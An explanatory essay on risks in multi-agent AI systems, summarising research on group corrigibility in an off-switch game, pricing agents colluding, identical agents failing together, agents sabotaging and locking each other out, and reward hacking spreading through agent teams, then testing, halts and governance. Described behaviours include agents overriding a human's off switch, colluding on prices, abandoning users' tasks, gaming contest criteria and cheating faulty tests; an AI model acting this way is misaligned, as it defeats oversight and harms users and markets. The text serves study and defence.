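Real people make mistakes, so the model has the person approve with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1). A larger β means more random decisions. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that if the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait exactly when

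|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent that is too confident in its judgment of an action will act without asking if it thinks the action is good, and will switch itself off if it thinks the action is bad.

They call an agent individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when all the other agents are off. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is a Nash equilibrium and no agent would do better than waiting in any equilibrium. (They consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises.)

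In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With σ = β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. These are agent 1's expected payoffs.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
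|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Waiting is best for agent 1 only if agent 2 is off. If agent 2 launches its campaign while agent 1 waits, the manager might run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to be harmful. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching campaign 1 as well. Agent 2 has a similar reason to launch when agent 1 does, and the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking.

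The general proof uses the value an agent's action adds when the other agent is already acting. For agent 1, this is z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂, where f is the joint value. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agent 1 is willing to wait in this situation exactly when its belief about z meets the single-agent condition. In the example, z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The threshold is therefore 0.16, and the mean is well above it.

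If the joint value is u₁ + u₂, then z = u₁, so the other agent's action makes no difference and corrigibility composes for any number of agents. But a small departure from addition is enough to break this. If two campaigns reinforced each other and were worth 0.15 more together than separately, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would have a mean of 0.55 for z, above the threshold of 0.5.

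An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which two competing countries each run a system that responds to cyber threats. The payoffs are invented to illustrate the point.

| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

There are two equilibria, one in which both systems wait for permission and one in which both act without it. If system A expects B to act, A does better by acting too, and each country ends up with 3 instead of 6. Agrawal and colleagues count this group as incorrigible because the bad equilibrium exists, even though the good one also exists.

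These results concern incentives in a simple model and don't measure how often real systems behave this way. The agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and don't update their beliefs. In the advertising example, "act" means overriding the manager's off switch, so a switch the agents couldn't override would stop the launch whatever they preferred. The problem also depends on human error, because no agent would be worse off for waiting if the manager always chose the best available option.

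### High prices without an agreement

Laws against price fixing usually target agreements between competitors. If every agent in a group obeys a rule against discussing prices with competitors, the group holds no such discussions. But this doesn't guarantee that prices stay competitive, which is the purpose of the rule.

Suppose two sellers pay 10 per unit for a product, and each of 100 customers will pay up to 14 and buys one unit from the cheaper seller. If both charge 14, each sells to 50 customers and earns 200 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399 that round, but if its rival responds by selling at cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price at 14 is worth 200/(1 − γ), which exceeds 399 if the discount factor γ is above about 0.5. With eight sellers, each earns only 50 per round at the high price, so γ must be above about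 0.87. To keep the price high, the sellers only need to observe each other's prices and expect a response to any cut.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without direct messages, they matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list of offers.

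Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion. The agreement on minimum prices clearly is, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices under strong competition. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report for the agents without messages.

Economists had studied the question with much simpler programs. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues reported that Q-learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it is doubtful whether they could do so by trial and error in a live market.

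Stephanie Assad and three colleagues looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Learned collusion would produce this pattern. But they had to infer from abrupt changes in pricing which stations used the software, and could not observe how the programs chose prices.

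### Many copies of one agent

Suppose each of 30 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is less than one in a trillion. If the agents are identical and all face the same situation, all 30 fail together on one day in a hundred. The average number of mistakes is 0.3 per day in both cases, and testing a single agent would show the same 1% failure rate.

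Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

Identical choices are more harmful when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. This might help one agent if the others sent requests less often, but when they all did it, they flooded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

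Copies of the same model are also poor at checking each other. If a reviewer misses one fault in ten, two independent reviewers both miss only one in a hundred, but two identical reviewers with the same information may still miss one in ten. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from a different model family.

The experiments probably overstate how similar deployed agents will be. Anthropic expects more variation in practice, because the agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But different histories don't guarantee independence. Anderson describes incidents in which agents in supposedly separate runs coordinated without permission.

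### Decisive facts that stay private

In the tiger problem, a team did badly because its members could not share what they had heard. Groups can also fail when their members have the same goal and are free to talk.

Suppose a group of four has to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A. Each also knows one point in favour of candidate B that the others don't. Each member alone counts three points for A and one for B, but if they pool what they know, B wins by four points to three.

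Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this type, with 400 runs per model. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of runs. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36% of runs, which is worse than guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the hard part was combining the facts. Researchers have found the same pattern in human groups, where people don't volunteer what only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree.

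A related test measured whether agents could detect a liar. One agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the truthful reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

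An operator can't fix both problems by telling agents to trust others more or less. More scepticism would protect an agent from the lying scout, but it would also make the group of four more likely to dismiss the one member with a decisive fact.

### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Any one of these tasks would have been harmless alone. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

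Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours each. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, undid the damage and asked for a person to step in.

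The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to settle such conflicts doesn't simply follow from its other abilities, and that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

A truce between agents can still leave users' tasks undone. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their conflict by holding a performance contest between the three languages, without asking the users what they wanted. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. One agent looked for contest criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

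Newer models also worked better in large teams, though not always because they cooperated more. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based game over 12 hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agents' code changes often conflicted, and much of their work never made it into the game. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the models produced bad games, and giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

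### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that work on a shared project usually read each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating can spread this way, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail that test, or stop and report the problem.

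In most team experiments, the agents also had a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check marked submissions "accepted" if they passed all the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
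| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that read those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat shows them a method that works. The experiments support both explanations, because agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones, but many copied the rejected ones too.

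Some agents cheated even when they had no earlier cheating to copy. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions about the system accepting code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record when it was left out.

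To test larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could read the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks without warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The planted cheater can't explain all of this cheating. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after reading six honest programs that had failed the faulty test. Honest failures may therefore have started much of the cheating in the networks. None of the agents cheated on the second problem the networks worked on.

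In a different experiment, the habit did carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time, up from 9% with none, while GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view. However, in work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Claude models may not be generally resistant. Every task in Vaid's experiments had a test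 that no program could pass without cheating, which gave agents more reason to cheat than most ordinary work would.

Warnings from honest agents helped, but less so when the cheat in the record was labeled as accepted. After a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the recorded cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

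## Testing and supervising a system while its other members change

Companies usually test a new policy with a randomised trial. They give one group the new version, leave a second group with the old one, and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if neither group affects the other. Vaid's agents affected each other by copying each other's work, and agents also do so whenever they compete for the same customers or the same road.

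### Two groups that share the same drivers

Suppose a ride-hailing company has 80 drivers, each with time for one ride in the next hour, and far more than 80 riders. It divides the riders into two equal groups, and under the old matching rule each group gets 40 rides. The company then gives the first group a new rule that reserves drivers slightly faster. That group now gets 44 rides and the other gets 36, so the new rule appears to produce 22% more rides. But it only moved four rides from one group to the other. The total is still 80, and it would still be 80 if every rider had the new rule.

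*The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) describes the same problem on sites such as Airbnb, where a listing made more attractive in a trial can take bookings from listings outside the trial. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, prove that the resulting error can be of the same order as the largest effect any change could have. The risk is greatest when a company randomises the more numerous side of the market, which many do because it gives a larger sample.

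Johari and Murthy recommend randomising the scarcer side. In the example, the company would apply the new rule to 40 of the 80 drivers. Every driver gets a ride either way, so both groups complete 40 rides and the trial correctly shows no gain. The smaller sample reduces precision only slightly, because the number of drivers limits the number of rides however many riders take part.

Their proof covers markets where customers book one after another and each listing takes a single booking. Real drivers also react to each other. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) point out in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* that a new fare rule for some drivers can change how the others behave. Another option is to randomise whole clusters of competing listings. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), work at Airbnb showed that this can reduce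 the error by 20% or more, though most of it could remain.

### Switching the whole market back and forth

In a switchback trial, the company alternates the whole market between the two rules, usually picking the rule for each period at random. Everyone is under the same rule at any moment, so the two rules never compete for drivers. The estimates are noisier, though, because a two-week trial with one-hour periods has only 336 observations, however many people take rides. Switchbacks also don't suit large changes to an app's interface, as *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) notes.

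The main technical problem is carry-over, the effect of one period's rule on later periods. Suppose another new rule does raise the total from 80 rides an hour to 84, because it leaves drivers in better places. Just after a switch, drivers are still where the previous rule left them, so the first hour gives the previous rule's result. If the company strictly alternates the rules, it gets these averages:

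| Time between switches | New rule, rides per hour | Old rule, rides per hour | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 83 | 81 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 83.5 | 80.5 | 3 |

The true gain is 4. The company can recover it by discarding the first hour of data after each switch, which is half its data if it switches every two hours. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, prove that discarding data this way is worthwhile, because halving the error then takes a trial slightly more than four times as long, instead of at least eight times. Bojinov and colleagues report that the effects of surge pricing typically fade within one or two hours, so the discarded periods can be short.

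Hu and Wager's proof assumes that the effects of past actions on the market fade at a steady rate, which excludes effects that build up or persist, such as those of other agents that learn slowly. Suppose a doorway robot always goes, and its maker tests more cautious software, which goes 5% of the time, by switching between the two versions every hour for a month. A partner that takes weeks to learn responds to the mixture, in which the robot goes 52.5% of the time. Going is then worth −4.8 to the partner, so it learns to wait, and the cautious software has no collisions during the trial. After the maker installs the cautious software permanently, the partner learns to go every time, as the competitor's robot did against cautious partners, and the two start to collide.

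Longer periods would give the partner time to adapt to each version, but *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that a long trial unrealistically relies on the market staying much the same throughout. Switching each region separately gives more observations but lets effects pass between regions. In a simulated ride-sharing trial in *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025), the bias stayed above 70% however long the periods were, which the paper attributes to these effects between regions.

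### How quickly a test result can expire

Even a perfect trial tests a policy only against the policies that other agents had at the time. It doesn't measure how much the result could change if those agents changed slightly.

Consider a run of 100 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so that the return lies between 0 and 100. Suppose the other agents' joint behaviour shifts by 1%, meaning that in any situation they do something different from before at most 1% of the time. Now imagine two runs side by side with the same luck, one with the others' old policies and one with their new ones. At each step, the others act identically in both runs with a probability of at least 99%. After t steps, the runs are still identical with a probability of at least 0.99ᵗ. Identical runs earn the same reward, and runs that have separated can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference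 in return is therefore at most

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the general form of this bound for a single agent whose model of its environment is slightly wrong. The bound applies here because when the other agents' policies change, so does Pᵢ, the transition rule that agent i experiences. An older bound gives about 50 because it keeps adding errors for runs that have already separated.

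Lobel and Parr also show that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. In their worst case, an agent slips into a state that gives no reward and that it cannot leave. For example, a delivery robot might receive 1 point per step until another machine traps it for the rest of the run. If the other machines' new policies create a 1% chance of trapping it at each step, it loses 37 points on average.

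Typical losses may be far smaller, because most systems recover. If the other machine blocks the robot for only one step each time, the robot loses 1 point on average, and if each block lasts ten steps, it loses about 9. Hu and Wager similarly expect ride-hailing markets to recover, because a poor dispatch decision matters less as drivers finish their trips and new requests arrive. Many changes in other agents' behaviour also don't affect a given agent's reward, and some raise it.

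The bound rises quickly with the number of agents. If ten others each shift by 1% independently, their joint behaviour can shift by 9.6%, and the return can change by more than 90 points. An operator also can't easily measure the shift, because the 1% limit has to hold in every situation. An update could completely change how a partner responds to an emergency that occurs once a year without affecting its behaviour in ordinary traffic.

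### Releasing changes gradually

Before each release, the team on Interstate 24 ran the policy on live data without giving it control. This kind of test addresses partial observability and the simulation-to-reality gap without putting anyone at risk. The team's experience is good evidence that the test is practical, but every release was tested this way, so there is no comparison with releases that weren't. The main drawback is the time it takes. The test also can't show how others will respond to the policy.

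A small release gives other agents something to respond to while limiting the damage if the policy fails. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend starting in an isolated test environment with few agents and a limited set of actions, then expanding as confidence grows. This advice rests mostly on common sense and engineering experience. A small release can easily miss rare failures, and it may be too small for other agents to adapt to, in which case they will respond only after the full release.

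Limiting how fast policies may update addresses non-stationarity, though the evidence is mainly theoretical. Smaller steps ended the doorway robots' cycle, and Lobel and Parr's bound falls to about 5 points when the other agents shift by only 0.1%. But ten such updates in the same direction can add up to a 1% shift, so an operator needs to compare each version with the last one its partners tested against, not just with the previous release. Even a small step can change which action is best for a partner, as at the doorway. The limits also delay urgent repairs, unless the rules exempt them, and slow an agent's response to real changes in its surroundings.

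### Keeping up with other agents' updates

Notifying agents when another member changes helps with partial observability. A doorway robot with only a bump sensor can't tell a faulty door from a partner that has started to go more often, but a message about the partner's new software would point to the likely cause. Reid and colleagues describe attestations, which are claims about an agent, such as which model version it runs, that other parties can verify. The argument for notice rests on reasoning rather than experiments. Companies that give notice lose some secrecy, because competitors learn when to look for new behaviour. Notice also doesn't cover in-context adaptation, where behaviour changes without a new version to announce.

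An operator that knows other agents in the system have changed can retest its own. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, dozens of agents are competing for the same slots, and the old test result is a poor guide to how the agent will perform. They suggest updating the tests regularly and comparing the agent with its own earlier behaviour, so that the operator can tell whether the agent or the marketplace has changed.

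Retesting becomes harder when many companies share a system. If 20 companies each update once a month, there is an update every day and a half on average. If one of them tests for a month before each release, the other 19 will all have changed their agents by the time it finishes. Common release dates would let everyone test the same combination of versions, but would slow everyone down. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in a shared environment, which requires companies to submit their agents and agree on who may see the results. A company can instead build imitations of the others' agents, but then the test depends on its guesses about them.

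### Fallbacks and halts

A fallback is a simple, well-tested mode that takes over when the learned policy fails or its sensors stop working. It addresses safety directly but usually reduces performance somewhat. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the other agents. Stopping, for example, is harmless for a robot approaching a doorway but dangerous for a car in a motorway lane.

Returning to an earlier version of the software is risky because it doesn't restore the other agents. Suppose the robot maker replaces the cautious software with the earlier version that always goes. The partner has meanwhile learned to go every time, so the two collide at every meeting until one changes. Systems of language models have a similar problem when an operator stops an agent that has delegated work to others, since the subagents may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass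 automatically to every subagent, and that subagents have a limited lifespan in case the signal doesn't reach them.

A halt stops the whole system, and the best-known examples are stock-market circuit breakers. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index pauses trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Halts are meant to interrupt feedback between agents that act faster than people can intervene. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, to which automated trading contributed, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. Prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in trading of the main share-index futures contract. This is encouraging, but it is a single event, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause.

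China had a worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016. Its thresholds of 5% and 7% ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them, which made a halt more likely. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents can't exploit them, whereas stock markets publish theirs so that traders know what to expect. Every halt also stops harmless activity, and machines in motion need a safe way to stop.

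### The Australian framework

The measures so far assume that someone can apply them. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, examine who can do so when agents cross organisational boundaries. The Australian government funded their framework, which the Australian AI Safety Institute issued in August 2026 as its first publication. The framework covers agents built on language models and sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

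| Tier | Main new risks | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Errors spread from agent to agent, agents agree on something false, human reviewers fall behind | The organisation itself |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Misread messages, collusion, overuse of shared resources, many agents reacting at once | Each organisation for its own agents, and the agreement or platform for shared limits, monitoring and halts |
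| No central authority | Fake identities, corrupted shared tools, agents that outlive their tasks | Each organisation can protect itself, but the rest needs standards bodies, infrastructure operators and governments |

The risks of each tier carry over to the next, where any one organisation has less control. In a middle-tier example, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Both agents handled the message format correctly. Preventing the mistake would have required a shared definition of the terms, which neither company can impose alone.

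In another example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have required a second check just before the purchase. The marketplace could have added a cooling-off period, but that would also have delayed every legitimate deal.

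A company may be in a less controlled tier than it thinks. A service built for human customers becomes part of a multi-agent system once customers send their own agents, even if the company changes nothing. In the most open tier, nobody can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who tried to do so might lack legal protection.

The framework is more useful for showing who can do what than as evidence that particular controls work. It lists controls that organisations can choose from, makes no policy recommendations, and commits the government to nothing. It also reports, based on consultations with companies, that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected different agents on purpose. Much of the framework therefore concerns systems that are not yet common.

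### Rules that already bind operators

Financial markets already have binding versions of several of these measures. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to test their software with the trading venue before first use, and again after any material change to the software or the venue's systems. At launch, firms must set limits on things like the size and number of orders, and they must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Venues must be able to halt trading.

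These rules cover staged release, retesting and halts, but they don't require a firm to retest after another firm's update. A firm's test results can therefore go out of date even when every firm follows the rules.

The American rule lets motorway speed limits drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, so it restricts the combination of neighbouring signs instead of each sign separately. This suits safety properties that can fail for the whole system even when each part satisfies them. However, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the rule applies to signs that form a group, so someone still has to decide whether two authorities' signs at a boundary belong to the same group.

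### Who should be responsible

Existing rules differ on who carries the main duty. The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between the developer of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Since 2011, US brokers that give customers access to an exchange have had to keep the risk checks under their own control. European trading rules give separate duties to the trading firm and the venue.

The case for making developers responsible is that only they can correct a flaw in the model, and one flaw can affect thousands of copies. But a developer often doesn't know which other agents its model will interact with or what permissions it will have. The failures in *EAIR* also depended heavily on the workplace, and no model was safest in every workplace.

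Operators know their agents' tasks and can restrict or stop them. Reid and colleagues want every agent to have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. But an operator can't inspect a competitor's agents, and restricting its own may put it at a disadvantage. If one company limits its agents' use of a shared resource, its competitors' agents can take what it leaves. If agents collude, their operator may even profit from the failure at its customers' expense.

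A shared platform can observe the agents' combined behaviour and enforce a common limit, as the repaired payment step in *EAIR* enforced a cap that separate agents had broken. But the platform may earn more when agents trade more, which gives it a reason to delay stopping them. To monitor them effectively, it would also need companies to share commercial data with it. On the open internet, there may be no platform to hold responsible.

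It makes sense to assign each preventive duty to whoever can carry it out. Developers can correct models, operators can restrict permissions, and platforms can enforce overall limits and halts. Assigning liability for compensation is harder because some harms result from many reasonable actions, with no decisive mistake. Reid and colleagues conclude that in such cases only the participating agents as a group can count as the cause, and they leave lawyers and regulators to decide who should pay.
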